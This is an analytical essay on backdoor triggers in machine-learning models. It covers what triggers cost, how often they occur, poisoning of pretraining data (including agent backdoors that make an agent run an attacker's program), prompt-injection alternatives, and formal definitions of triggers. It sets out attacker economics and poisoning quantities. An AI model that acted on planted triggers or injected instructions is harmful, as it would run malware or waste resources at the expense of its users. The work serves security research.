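An operator who tests the system with carefully written questions will see almost nothing wrong. The important unknown is how many real questions contain errors. Long and colleagues acknowledge that they have no precise data on search queries, so they rely on reports of 13.5 mistakes per 100 words in emails and 39 per 100 words in social media posts. This is weak evidence because people write queries differently from emails and posts.

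If the email figure applied to queries, the trigger would occur too often for the backdoor to stay hidden. Suppose each word has a 13.5% chance of containing a mistake, independently of the others. A six-word question would then contain at least one mistake with probability 1 − 0.865⁶, or about 58%. At the 19% success rate for Natural Questions, the attacker's passages would appear in the top five results for about 11% of these questions. Users who searched for a simple fact and got spam would surely complain. The true figure could be lower, because many mistakes in emails may be of kinds that don't activate the backdoor.

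An attacker could make the trigger rarer by using only one kind of error, but the choice of error also affects how well the trigger works. When the researchers trained and tested the backdoor on one kind of error at a time on WebQuestions, wrong verb forms worked 20% of the time and wrong prepositions worked 2% of the time.

A trigger's frequency should be measured after the service has processed the question, because processing can remove the trigger. When Long and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase the questions in a smaller version of the WebQuestions test, the share of questions that returned one of the attacker's passages in the top five results fell from 6.6% to 0.1%, about the same as for grammatically correct questions. They consider this defense impractical, partly because developers would have to set it up in advance. But a search service that already corrects its users' grammar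 would remove most of these triggers even if nobody knew about the backdoor.

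## What a trigger costs and what else the attacker could do

A trigger can be not worth using even if it reaches the model intact, works almost every time and rarely occurs by chance. The backdoor takes effort to plant and exposes the attacker to some risk, and there may be an easier way to get the same result.

### Four costs

To use a backdoor, an attacker has to plant it, design a trigger, present the trigger, and risk being discovered. The attacker plants the backdoor once per model, but has to start again if the owner switches to a model trained on other data. The trigger usually has to be designed only once too, but some triggers, such as the alternative ones that Abad and colleagues searched for, need a new computation for every image. The attacker has to present the trigger at every attempt, unless ordinary users supply it. Every activation, including accidental ones, makes discovery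 more likely.

These costs depend on what the attacker has access to.

| Cost | Attacker can only add training data | Attacker can change the weights | Attacker distributes the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting | Getting enough examples past the developer's filters, without seeing the result | A short fine-tuning run or a direct edit | The same, plus persuading people to use the model |
| Designing | Choosing a trigger before the model exists | Trying out triggers on the model | Trying out triggers, with a particular audience in mind |
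| Presenting | Depends on the delivery channel | Depends on the delivery channel | Depends on the channel, and on finding out who uses the model |
| Discovery | Loss of the backdoor | Loss of the backdoor, and probably of the access | Loss of the backdoor, and of the distributor's good name |

The consequences of discovery can deter an attacker. Dawson, Umer and Polikar (2022), in *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks*, consider it unrealistic that a company would plant backdoors in models it trains for customers, because discovery would ruin its reputation. Their argument is convincing for an established company, but someone using an anonymous account has much less to lose.

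### Planting through training data

Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 poisoned documents in all their models, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success rate for a given number of poisoned examples. A developer therefore can't prevent the attack by collecting more clean data.

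But the backdoor that 250 documents produced only makes a model write gibberish. Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would persist through the further training that turns a raw language model into a product. In a separate experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, more training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more useful backdoor, from the poisoned training data to the finished agent. They poisoned only the general text that a model learns from first, then used clean data to turn the model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run the attacker's program. One trigger was a string of rare punctuation marks, which the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other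 was any file path containing a particular company's name, which the company's own employees would supply. The table shows the share of prompts on which the finished agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries.

| Model size (parameters) | Company name in a file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

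The file path, which takes the attacker no effort or money to present, also worked much better than the rare string. The tests may explain part of the gap, because the file path was part of the user's request, while the rare string was in material attached to an unrelated task. The rates are also lower for a single try, which matters more for the rare string because the attacker may have to spend effort or money each time to present it.

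Planting this backdoor took about 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the training text, which is far more than 250. With only 2,500, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts in the largest model, in a single training run. Hu and colleagues did not try the file paths with so few documents, so planting that more dangerous trigger could take far fewer than the 500,000 used in their main experiment.

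The attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment on a web page would get that far. They simulated the process on saved pages, without posting anything on real sites:

1. About 3.4% of the pages had comments.
2. When a page had comments, the software that extracts its text kept them 71.9% of the time.
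3. Of the pages whose comments remained, 5.5% passed the filters that developers use to remove poor text.

Multiplying these gives about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final data would have to try about 190,000 pages. Most of those pages have no comments and the attacker can skip them, so the attacker's software would have to post only about 6,300 comments. For 500,000 poisoned pages, it would have to post nearly 13 million.

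Even the smaller figure is uncertain. Many sites block automated comments, and other developers filter their data differently. The comments in the simulation also averaged 37.5 words, while Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments might not plant the same backdoor. Advertisements, another way to put text on other people's pages, did not work because their text never reached the extracted version of the page.

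Graf and colleagues also trained models on poisoned text that favored one brand over another, with no trigger. In their largest model, the poison raised the preference for the brand by 19 percentage points, but ordinary instruction training reduced this to 2.6 points. The remaining effect was weaker in larger models, whereas Hu and colleagues' backdoors got stronger with model size. This may be because clean training often touches on a model's general opinions but almost never includes a backdoor's trigger. If so, the trigger helps the attacker by protecting the planted behavior from later training.

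An attacker can use too much poison as well as too little. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a small agent model. The number of poisoned examples decided whether the backdoor worked, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but near the threshold the outcome varied by chance between runs. If the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, the agent began to misbehave without the trigger. An attacker who can't see the trained model has to guess an amount between these limits.

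### Planting with access to the weights

An attacker who has the weights can skip all of this. In *BadReasoner*, Yi, Fei and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor that makes a model reason for longer than it needs to. They lightly fine-tuned the model on a few hundred examples, and as few as 40 poisoned ones were enough. Lazarus, a more recent technique from Microsoft, needs no retraining. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that small changes to a model can make an agent carry out an attacker's command when the trigger appears.

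Getting someone to use the altered model is harder, but almost anyone can distribute one. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues count more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads. This shows that an unknown uploader can reach a large audience, though it isn't evidence that any of these models has a backdoor.

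### Designing the trigger

Designing a trigger used to be slow for attacks in which the poisoned pictures keep their correct labels, so that a person checking the data sees nothing wrong. Most of the stronger methods train a model of their own or run a long search to find a pattern. *Checkerboard* reports that such methods took roughly 17 minutes to 28 hours to produce the poisoned pictures, while its own pattern took less than a tenth of a second.

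The pattern comes from a calculation rather than from data. Neighboring pixels in natural photographs tend to have similar brightness, so a pattern stands out most if every pixel differs from its neighbors. If gᵢ is the change in brightness at pixel i, limited to between −1 and 1, the main part of the problem is to maximize

Σ (gᵢ − gⱼ)²

over all pairs of pixels i and j that are next to each other, horizontally or vertically. Each term is largest when one pixel is at 1 and the other at −1. A checkerboard achieves this for every pair at once, whatever pictures the victim uses.

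Even when a trigger takes no effort to design, the rest of the attack does. On CIFAR-10, 20 poisoned pictures gave a success rate of 95.7% with one common type of model but only 35.8% with another, and an attacker who supplies data may not know which type the victim will train. On a set of larger photographs, the attack needed 520 poisoned pictures to reach 83.8%. Those pictures made up 0.4% of the dataset but 40% of the target category, a share that few outsiders could supply.

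There is also a trade-off between how easily an attacker can plant a trigger and how well it withstands blurring. Strong blurring reduced the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 to almost zero. With a coarser checkerboard and 100 poisoned pictures instead of 20, the attack succeeded 51% to 71% of the time despite the blurring.

### Using an adversarial patch instead

An attacker who can put a sticker on a road sign may not need a backdoor, because the sticker could be an adversarial patch, a pattern that makes an unmodified model give the attacker's chosen answer for almost any picture that contains it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that a backdoor with a pixel-pattern trigger has the same effect in a "strictly inferior threat model", because the attacker has to change the model as well as the input.

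This is a strong argument against some triggers, but "strictly" overstates it. To compute a patch, the attacker needs a copy of the model or at least the ability to query it. Someone who contributes pictures to a dataset may have neither and could still plant a backdoor. The argument applies best to an attacker who has access to both the finished model and its input.

Even that attacker might gain something from a backdoor, such as reliability, since training teaches the model to respond to the trigger. Clean models gave the target answer for at most 5.2% of pictures with the checkerboard, so the pattern would be useless without the backdoor. But this doesn't show that backdoors are more reliable than patches optimized for a clean model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compare what the two kinds of attack require and can do, not how often they succeed.

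A clearer advantage of a backdoor over an adversarial patch is that its trigger can be simple. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov backdoored a classifier of ordinary photographs so that a single pixel activates the backdoor, and Wenger and colleagues used bandanas and sunglasses bought from shops. An adversarial patch has to be whatever pattern the model happens to respond to. A backdoor can also have more complicated effects. In one experiment, a model that counted the faces in a picture secretly identified particular people when the trigger was present. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that an earlier adversarial pattern could also switch a model to another task, but it covered almost 90% of the image.

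An attacker can reuse a patch on many pictures, just as they can reuse a trigger, so reuse is less of an advantage for the trigger than it might seem. If the owner trains a new model and the poisoned pictures are still in the dataset, the old trigger may work again, whereas the attacker would have to check whether the old patch still does.

A backdoor's most important advantage over an adversarial patch is that ordinary users can supply its trigger, whereas someone always has to add the patch. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov make this point themselves, and their criticism applies only to backdoors that require someone to change the input.

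### Whole-image patterns and real sensors

Dawson and colleagues argue that triggers covering the whole image have little practical use, because they are hard to present to a camera and backdoors would do the most damage in systems that use sensors. This seems right for a camera on a car or above a door, and it would rule out the checkerboard trigger.

Many systems receive files, so an attacker does not always need a sensor to capture the trigger. In *Checkerboard*, the attacker adds the pattern to an input "under its control", which describes a seller uploading a product photo quite well.

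An attacker who can edit every pixel of an uploaded file can also add an adversarial pattern to it, without poisoning anything. A backdoor is then worth planting mainly if the attacker can't study the model, or if the model resists adversarial patterns but still responds to the trigger.

### Using a prompt instead

With language models, an attacker often has an even simpler alternative, which is to write text that gets the desired behavior. Yi and colleagues' backdoor is a good test case. The attacker publishes a model, waits for a company to deploy it, and then sends it questions followed by the word "TODO" to make the company pay for unnecessary computation. The trigger made the models write about two to five times as much, without making their answers less accurate.

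*OverThink* (2025) describes an attack with the same aim that doesn't require planting a backdoor in the model. The attacker hides puzzles in material the model will read, such as a web page, and the model uses extra reasoning to solve them. On three sets of questions, this multiplied the amount of reasoning by 12, 13 and 46. The models and questions differed from those of Yi and colleagues, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but the prompt-based attack had a much larger effect.

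An attacker who can send questions could, even more easily, send extra ones without the trigger. On simple math problems, one of the backdoored models wrote an average of 135 tokens without the trigger and 458 with the word repeated twice, so four ordinary questions would cost the company more than one triggered question. The backdoor might still help the attacker if the company limits the number of questions but not the length of the answers.

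Yi and colleagues argue that their attack is harder to notice than prompt-based attacks, because those add text unrelated to the user's question. This is plausible when a person reads the prompts. But Yi and colleagues did not compare how often filters catch the two kinds of attack, and *OverThink* reports that its puzzles easily get past safety filters.

Anyone who can put Hu and colleagues' rare string on a page that an agent reads can put a malicious instruction there instead. The string is more useful to the attacker than an instruction only if the agent ignores such instructions, or if a filter removes them but lets the string through. With the file-path trigger, the attacker doesn't have this alternative, because they don't control any text that the agent reads.

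### When the payoff is positive

The costs and alternatives can go into one inequality. The attacker gains from planting and using a backdoor if

n(sG − c) − P − D − dL > max(0, A)

where

- n is the number of attempts, and s is the end-to-end success rate
- G is the gain from each success, and c is the cost of presenting the trigger once
- P and D are the costs of planting the backdoor and designing the trigger
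- d is the probability of discovery, and L is the resulting loss, including later gains that the attacker misses
- A is the net payoff of the best alternative.

If ordinary users supply the trigger, n is the number of times they do so and c is zero. The zero on the right represents the attacker's option to do nothing.

In the marketplace that screens sellers' photos, the faint pattern had an end-to-end success rate of 47.5%. Suppose the attacker wants to list 1,000 banned items and gains $20 from each approved listing. The attacker could instead photograph the items in plain packaging, which gets them past the classifier 30% of the time. All of these figures are invented.

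| | Backdoor | Plain packaging |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from approved listings | $9,500 | $6,000 |
| Preparing and uploading 1,000 photos | −$1,000 | −$500 |
| Planting and design | −$3,100 | $0 |
| Expected loss from discovery (20% of $5,000) | −$1,000 | $0 |
| Net payoff | $4,400 | $5,500 |

The backdoor works more often than plain packaging and makes a profit, but plain packaging makes more. With 2,000 photos, the backdoor would have the higher payoff, $12,900 against $11,000, because the planting cost stays the same. That assumes the extra uploads don't make discovery more likely. If they raised its probability to 60%, the backdoor's payoff would fall to $10,900, slightly less than that of plain packaging.

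The answer also depends on when the attacker decides. Once the backdoor is in the model, the $3,100 has been spent whether or not the attacker uses the trigger. Using it on 1,000 photos is then worth $7,500, compared with $5,500 from plain packaging, so the attacker should use it even though planting the backdoor wasn't worth $3,100. An evaluator testing a model that already contains a backdoor should therefore leave out the cost of planting. If plain packaging fooled the classifier 45% of the time, it would bring in $8,500, and the attacker would have no reason to use even a trigger that was already planted.

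### Evidence of use outside research

There appears to be no reliable public report of an attacker using a backdoor trigger against a deployed model. The recent publications, including Lazarus, are demonstrations. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) explains how poisoned datasets and altered models can make coding agents run malicious programs, and Microsoft, which published it, labels it as research.

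The lack of reports is only weak evidence that attackers usually have easier options, because the result of a backdoor activating can look like an ordinary mistake. Comparing a downloaded model with the original may not reveal the backdoor either. Harabor and colleagues point out that every abliterated model differs from its original anyway, so a user would have trouble telling whether someone had also added a backdoor.

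## Why no single formal definition fits every deployment

An evaluator needs to know a lot about a deployment to judge whether an attacker can deliver a trigger, whether the trigger survives until it reaches the model, how often it occurs by chance, and what resources it requires. Researchers who prove theorems or compare defenses would prefer a definition of a usable trigger that depends only on the model and its inputs, and they have proposed several. Most of these definitions limit how a trigger may change an input. Each limit makes sense in some deployments but misclassifies triggers in others.

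### Limiting the distance from the original input

Abad and colleagues call a function T a trigger for the model f if it meets two conditions:

d(T(x), x) ≤ ε₁

P(f(T(x)) = target) ≥ 1 − ε₂

Here d measures the distance between two inputs, and ε₁ and ε₂ are small positive numbers. The definition requires the trigger to change the input only a little and almost always produce the attacker's answer. A faint pattern blended into a whole image fits this definition well, because blending with strength α changes no pixel by more than α.

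Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, also require closeness, but they add a secret key. In their definition, a backdoor consists of two algorithms. One trains the model and produces the key. The other, called Activate, uses the key to turn an input x into a new input x′ such that

‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and f(x′) = −f(x)

where the model's two possible answers are 1 and −1, and γ is the largest change allowed.

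"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor and then sells customers advice on how to alter a few details of their applications, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves them. Requiring the altered application to stay close to the original is sensible here, because a customer who wants $20,000 loses nothing by asking for $20,013, but asking for $2,000 would defeat the purpose. The digits the customer enters also presumably reach the model unchanged.

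One of the constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues depends on exact inputs. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, but that anyone can check with a public key. The backdoored model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and it gives the attacker's answer whenever the signature is valid. Someone who has seen many triggered inputs still can't make a new one without the secret key. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built a version for images that hides the message and signature in the lowest-order bits of certain pixels. JPEG compression alters those bits, so this trigger probably wouldn't survive an ordinary photo upload. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that error-correcting codes could make a signature less fragile, as long as the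 damage is much smaller than the trigger.

A closeness limit suits a camera at a door much less well. Suppose a picture of a face has 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1. Sunglasses darken 1,200 pixels by 0.6 each, while a noise pattern shifts all 10,000 by 0.03 each. The table uses these invented figures to compare the two changes by three common measures of distance.

| Change | Largest change to any pixel | Share of pixels changed | Euclidean distance |
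|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 0.6 | 12% | 20.8 |
| Noise | 0.03 | 100% | 3.0 |

If d is the largest change to any pixel and ε₁ is 0.1, the noise counts as a trigger and the sunglasses don't. This is the opposite of what an attacker can use at the door, where anyone can wear sunglasses but nobody can produce the noise in front of a camera. The sunglasses also worked almost every time on the models that Wenger and colleagues backdoored. Raising ε₁ to 0.6 would admit the sunglasses, but it would also let an attacker turn any picture into a uniform gray, which changes no pixel by more than 0.5. The limit would then no longer keep the input recognizable.

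If d instead counts changed pixels, with a limit of 15%, the sunglasses now qualify and the noise no longer does. That is right for the door but wrong for a service that accepts uploaded files. Anyone who chooses d is therefore making an assumption about the deployment, usually without stating it.

Abad and colleagues partly acknowledge that no single definition fits every deployment. They note that no obvious distance measure describes some triggers, such as those that warp the image. In discussing whether a trigger survives compression and resizing, they decline to choose a measure, because a change that is small by one measure may be large by another and realistic scenarios differ. Their success condition also excludes some attacks they study unless ε₂ is large. The warping trigger worked only 54% to 87% of the time in their models, so it would meet the condition in all of them only if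 ε₂ were at least 0.46.

A distance limit makes even less sense when nobody alters the input. A recording of Judi Dench activated the backdoor that Krčo and colleagues planted, but it wasn't an altered version of another recording, so there is no original to measure its distance from. An evaluator could choose a substitute, such as the same sentence in someone else's voice, but would then be measuring a change that nobody made.

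### Limiting what a person would notice

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, replace distance with human judgment. They require four things. The model must be accurate on ordinary inputs, the trigger must produce the target answer, the same transformation must work on most inputs, and a person must still classify the input as before. If H(x) is the answer a person would give, this last condition is roughly

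H(T(x)) = H(x) for almost all x

If a trigger must leave the input recognizable to people, sunglasses qualify, because a guard who knows the wearer will usually still recognize that person. Warped pictures also qualify, as long as people can tell what they show.

Nobody can compute H, however. Tao and colleagues call it "not realistic" and offer a practical version that brings distance back:

Φ(r(T(x)), r(x)) ≤ β

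Here r describes the input in some chosen way, Φ measures the distance between two descriptions, and β is a small limit. For a patch, r keeps the pixels and Φ counts how many have changed. For a photo filter, r summarizes the picture's style. The definition is general enough to also cover pictures described by their frequencies, that is, by how gradually or rapidly brightness varies. Patterns found this way resembled raindrops or water waves and forced a chosen answer in 20 clean models, with an average success rate of 89.4%.

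Tao and colleagues conclude that one general definition covers all 20 types of attack they studied. It covers them because they chose r and Φ separately for different groups of attacks. One of the 20 attacks combines halves of two photographs, so it replaces half the pixels, and only a very permissive β would allow that. The definition is a template, and an evaluator can't use it to decide whether something is a trigger until someone has chosen r, Φ and β.

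Even with a perfect H, the definition suits only deployments in which a person sees the inputs and would react if something looked wrong. That is true of a guarded entrance but not of an agent that reads web pages overnight, which a trigger could still affect even if it made a page unreadable to people. For a task such as writing a poem, there may be no correct answer that the trigger must leave unchanged. The definition also lets through the noise pattern at the door, because people would see the same face with or without it and the definition doesn't require that an attacker be able to produce the pattern there.

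### Setting no limit on the change

Other definitions do without closeness altogether. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, defines a trigger as any input that a yes-or-no rule V accepts, and calls this rule the verifier. V(x) is 1 if x is a trigger and 0 if it isn't. An attacker has planted the backdoor successfully if two kinds of error are rare:

P(the backdoor stays dormant | V(x) = 1) ≤ δ₁

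P(the backdoor activates | V(x) = 0) ≤ δ₀

The limit on δ₀ matters because a model that gives the attacker's output for every input has a perfect attack success rate but no real trigger.

This definition handles sunglasses, a person's voice, a writing style and a topic equally well. It suits Kaneko's purpose, which was to find out whether a defender can reconstruct V. The defender is the model's owner or an auditor, and has the weights and a sample of inputs labeled as triggers or non-triggers. The attacker can plant the backdoor only through the labels of the training examples.

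In Kaneko's proof, a training procedure that plants V from labeled examples has in effect learned V from them. A defender with as many labeled examples can run the same procedure and learn V too, so an attacker can't use this kind of poisoning to plant a rule that is too hard to learn. This result doesn't apply to Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors because they enter the model by other routes, such as the random numbers used in training.

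The definition leaves out too much to judge whether a trigger is viable. Under it, a rule that accepts pictures with the faint noise is an equally good verifier for the upload service and for the camera at the door. The error rates also depend on which inputs the evaluator averages over, and Kaneko lets the attacker choose those inputs, so the rate of false activations on the deployment's own traffic could be quite different.

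*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) restricts the attacker in another way. In its game, the attacker changes a function's output on one input, the trigger, while leaving it the same almost everywhere else. The defender then tries to recognize the trigger when it arrives. Defense is possible because the attacker's strategy has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. Real attackers usually choose triggers that are easy to present, such as a bandana or a brand name, so a guarantee for random triggers may not protect against them.

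### Why every model would then count as backdoored

If a definition sets no limit, ordinary models have backdoors too. Suppose T replaces every picture with the same photograph of a speed limit sign. An accurate sign detector will answer "speed limit" each time, so T has a 100% success rate on a model that nobody has tampered with. Kaneko's conditions have the same problem if someone can choose V afterwards. An accurate detector answers "speed limit" for almost every picture of a speed limit sign and almost no others, so it implements the rule "the picture shows a speed limit sign" very well.

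*Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018) uses backdoors as watermarks, which let owners prove that a model is theirs. It defines a backdoor as a set of inputs with wrong labels. Any imperfect model fits this definition if the set consists of its own mistakes. This is not a problem for watermarking, because the owner chooses the set before planting the backdoor. But an evaluator who searches a finished model for triggers has no set chosen in advance, so the definition does not help them distinguish a backdoor from ordinary mistakes.

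These examples are artificial, but clean models also contain patterns that work much like planted triggers. Tao and colleagues call them natural backdoors, and found 315 of them in 56 normally trained models downloaded from the internet, with at least one in every model. Scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65. One natural trigger, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels covering less than 1% of the picture, made an image classifier give the target answer for 93.8% of 50,000 test pictures. Adding the word "tomatoes" to test movie reviews could reverse a review classifier's output on 90% of them.

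Natural backdoors have already complicated tests of defenses. *EX-RAY* (2021) describes a round of TrojAI, a competition to find backdoored models, in which up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. Competitors' scanners wrongly flagged many of these models. In the published example, the trigger for a small bird called a junco looks like a junco's eyes and beak. The classifier has learned what juncos look like and responds too strongly to parts of one.

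Tao and colleagues argue that natural backdoors are as dangerous as planted ones because an attacker can exploit either. That is a good reason to include natural backdoors when assessing what an attacker could do to a system, provided the attacker can find the pattern and deliver it. Tao and colleagues assume an attacker who has a copy of the model, which many attackers don't. The difference between the two kinds can still matter to the model's owner, because a planted backdoor shows that someone tampered with the model, whereas *EX-RAY* argues that nobody should blame a model's creator for natural ones. A company therefore needs to tell them apart when deciding whether to trust a supplier, but may not need to when deciding whether a camera can safely control a door.

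A definition can exclude natural backdoors by requiring that someone planted the pattern. *DeepPayload* (2021) does this by defining a backdoor as an injected pattern that makes the model give the attacker's output "if and only if" the trigger is in the input. The "only if" is too strict for many real backdoors. For example, hats often set off the bandana backdoor that Wenger and colleagues planted. The word "injected" is a deeper problem because it refers to the model's history, and an evaluator may have only the model and its training data.

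### When a planted trigger looks like a natural feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that you can't tell from the data alone whether someone planted a trigger. They generated images of hats and pasted them onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, without changing the labels. A model trained on the altered collection was more likely to label a picture of something else "cat" when they added a hat to it.

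If photographers had taken the same pictures of cats in hats, with nothing pasted in, their dataset would be identical to the attacker's, and a given training run would produce the same model from either. No test of the data or the model could show which dataset came from the attacker. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, a planted trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature.

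Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model label it "tennis ball", and Khaddaj and colleagues point out that this would count as a backdoor under most definitions. They also cite earlier work in which deer antlers had a similar effect on models trained on CIFAR-10.

Any defense that claims to detect planted triggers therefore has to assume something, and Khaddaj and colleagues identify four common assumptions:

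- Poisoned examples look unusual in the model's internal activity. An attacker who knows about the defense can design examples that don't.
- The trigger has a particular form, such as a small size. A hat can break this assumption and still look natural.
- Poisoned examples don't help the model with clean ones. Attacks that keep the correct labels can get around this.
- The clean data contains enough widespread features for a model to do well without relying on any small group of examples. In real datasets, some useful features appear in only a few examples.

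*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion using statistics. Under very general assumptions, no detector can work against every attack without information about the attacker.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with a certain feature, after training on exactly k other examples that have it. The feature's strength is

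s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Suppose the output is the probability of a correct answer. If it rises from 40% to 48% when the number of training examples with the feature goes from 10 to 11, the feature's strength at 10 examples is eight percentage points. The defense removes the training examples that contain the strongest feature, and it worked against a range of standard attacks.

Khaddaj and colleagues defend the assumption that the planted trigger is the strongest feature by arguing that any stronger feature would itself make a better trigger, so there would be no reason to flag the planted one first. This is reasonable if an attacker can present any feature equally easily. At the door, though, a hat that works 70% of the time is a better trigger than a noise pattern that works every time, because a visitor can wear the hat. Strong features can also be innocent. Khaddaj and colleagues give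 the example of a rare dog breed, where adding one more picture to the training data quickly improves the model's accuracy on that breed.

Information from outside the dataset can sometimes settle whether someone planted a trigger. A record showing that one anonymous account uploaded all the cats in hats would be strong evidence. The trigger's origin may not matter if an evaluator only wants to know whether an attacker could use it. Visitors can wear hats whether the association between hats and cats came from an attacker or from photographers.

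### What the attacker can do to the input

The problem with distance limits came up earlier in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail, usually one the attacker hasn't tampered with. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found that well over fifty papers on defenses used nearly the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random input and may change it by up to a fixed distance. They looked for a real system in which an attacker would have to obey these rules and couldn't find one.

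They propose starting instead from the attacker's action space, the set of inputs the attacker could actually submit. They describe five kinds of action space, and the table pairs each with one of their examples and a backdoor trigger that would fit.

| What the attacker can submit | Example from Gilmer and colleagues | Backdoor trigger that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody can detect | No convincing example found | A very faint pixel pattern |
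| A given input with any changes that preserve its content | A boxing match streamed past a copyright filter | Altered last digits in a loan application |
| Any input that looks genuine | A disguised face at an entrance with cameras and guards | A bandana |
| Any input with the required content | A spam email that still advertises something | A pattern on a photo of banned goods |
| Any input at all | A face scan to unlock a stolen phone | A trigger word in the attacker's own prompt |

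People watching a pirated boxing match don't mind an odd border or a cropped picture, so the attacker has no reason to keep the changes small. A spammer has no given email to stay close to. A defense that stops only small changes is therefore designed around a limit that neither attacker faces.

Gilmer and colleagues also explain why the distance between two images is a poor measure of how different they look to people. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel is hardly visible, but for most photographs it produces a large distance by the usual measures. Two altered pictures can be equally far from the original even when one looks almost the same as the original and the other looks badly damaged.

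Gilmer and colleagues tested a defended model that reads handwritten digits. The model had withstood many attempts to break it with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. They let the attacker change only the background, by any amount, so that people could still read the digit. The model's accuracy under this attack was 0%. In a simpler attack, they drew a line across the picture at a random angle, and the median attack needed only six tries to cause an error. The model's earlier results were valid only for attackers who kept their changes small.

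The same reasoning applies to backdoors, because an attacker who has planted one still has to get a suitable input to the model. But the five action spaces don't fully cover backdoors. Gilmer and colleagues treat the difficulty of making something physically as a separate constraint, so an evaluator has to add that constraint for the bandana trigger. They also assume that the attacker supplies the input, so their action spaces omit triggers that other people supply, such as Judi Dench's voice or a shopper's request for sneakers.

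### The case for one definition

One good reason to want a single definition that ignores the deployment is that it makes results comparable. If every researcher chose a different scenario, nobody could tell whether a new defense was better than an older one. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that without formal definitions, research can become a cat-and-mouse game of rival claims about attack and detection. Gilmer and colleagues criticize the distance rules but accept that they made follow-up research easier, because anyone could measure the result.

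Researchers can compare results without a definition that is independent of the deployment. They could do so just as easily by all testing against the same described deployment, such as a service that accepts compressed photos or a camera at a door. General theorems don't need such a definition either. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) leaves the set of changes available to the attacker as a parameter, so its theorem covers many kinds of attacker and a user can specify the relevant one. It proves that, under its conditions, a backdoor attack exists only if the type of model has spare capacity to memorize wrong labels for inputs that those changes produce.

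Comparable numbers can also mislead, as they did with the distance rules. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the researchers who proposed the rules, including Gilmer's co-author Ian Goodfellow, meant them as a toy problem and hoped that solutions would carry over to other settings. The best solutions mostly optimized the distance measure directly and didn't seem to carry over.

Another reason is safety. Deployments change, and a company may connect a model built for uploaded files to a camera. A defense that stops the most powerful attacker should also stop every weaker one, because a more powerful attacker can always imitate a weaker one, as Gilmer and colleagues note. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* adds that a defense should give the attacker the advantage, because the attacker can adapt to it.

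A single definition could fit every deployment if attackers could be ranked from weakest to strongest, but often they can't be. An attacker who can shift every pixel by 0.03 can't reproduce the effect of wearing sunglasses, and an attacker wearing sunglasses can't make those pixel shifts. A definition that covers both has to allow both kinds of change. A definition that covers every possible attacker has to allow any input, so even a perfect sign detector fails it, because the attacker can show the detector a real speed limit sign.

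A strict closeness limit also makes results about attacks stronger and results about defenses weaker. Goldwasser and colleagues show that an attacker can plant a backdoor that needs only a tiny change to the input, and their result also covers attackers who can make larger changes to the same input, since they can make the tiny one too. But a defense that stops tiny changes may still fail against large ones. A definition that works well for proving that a threat exists can therefore be a poor choice for certifying that a model is safe.

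Preparing for an attacker who isn't there can also be expensive. Goodfellow, in a part of the paper that gives his own view, argues that researchers should approximate the conditions in which people will use the model, including how often an attacker is present. In one comparison of image classifiers, a defended model was worth using only if attacks made up at least 7.1% of inputs. Invented numbers show how such a threshold arises. If a defense costs 2 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains 26 points on attacked ones, it breaks even when a share p of inputs are attacks and

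26p = 2(1 − p)

which gives p = 2/28, or about 7.1%.

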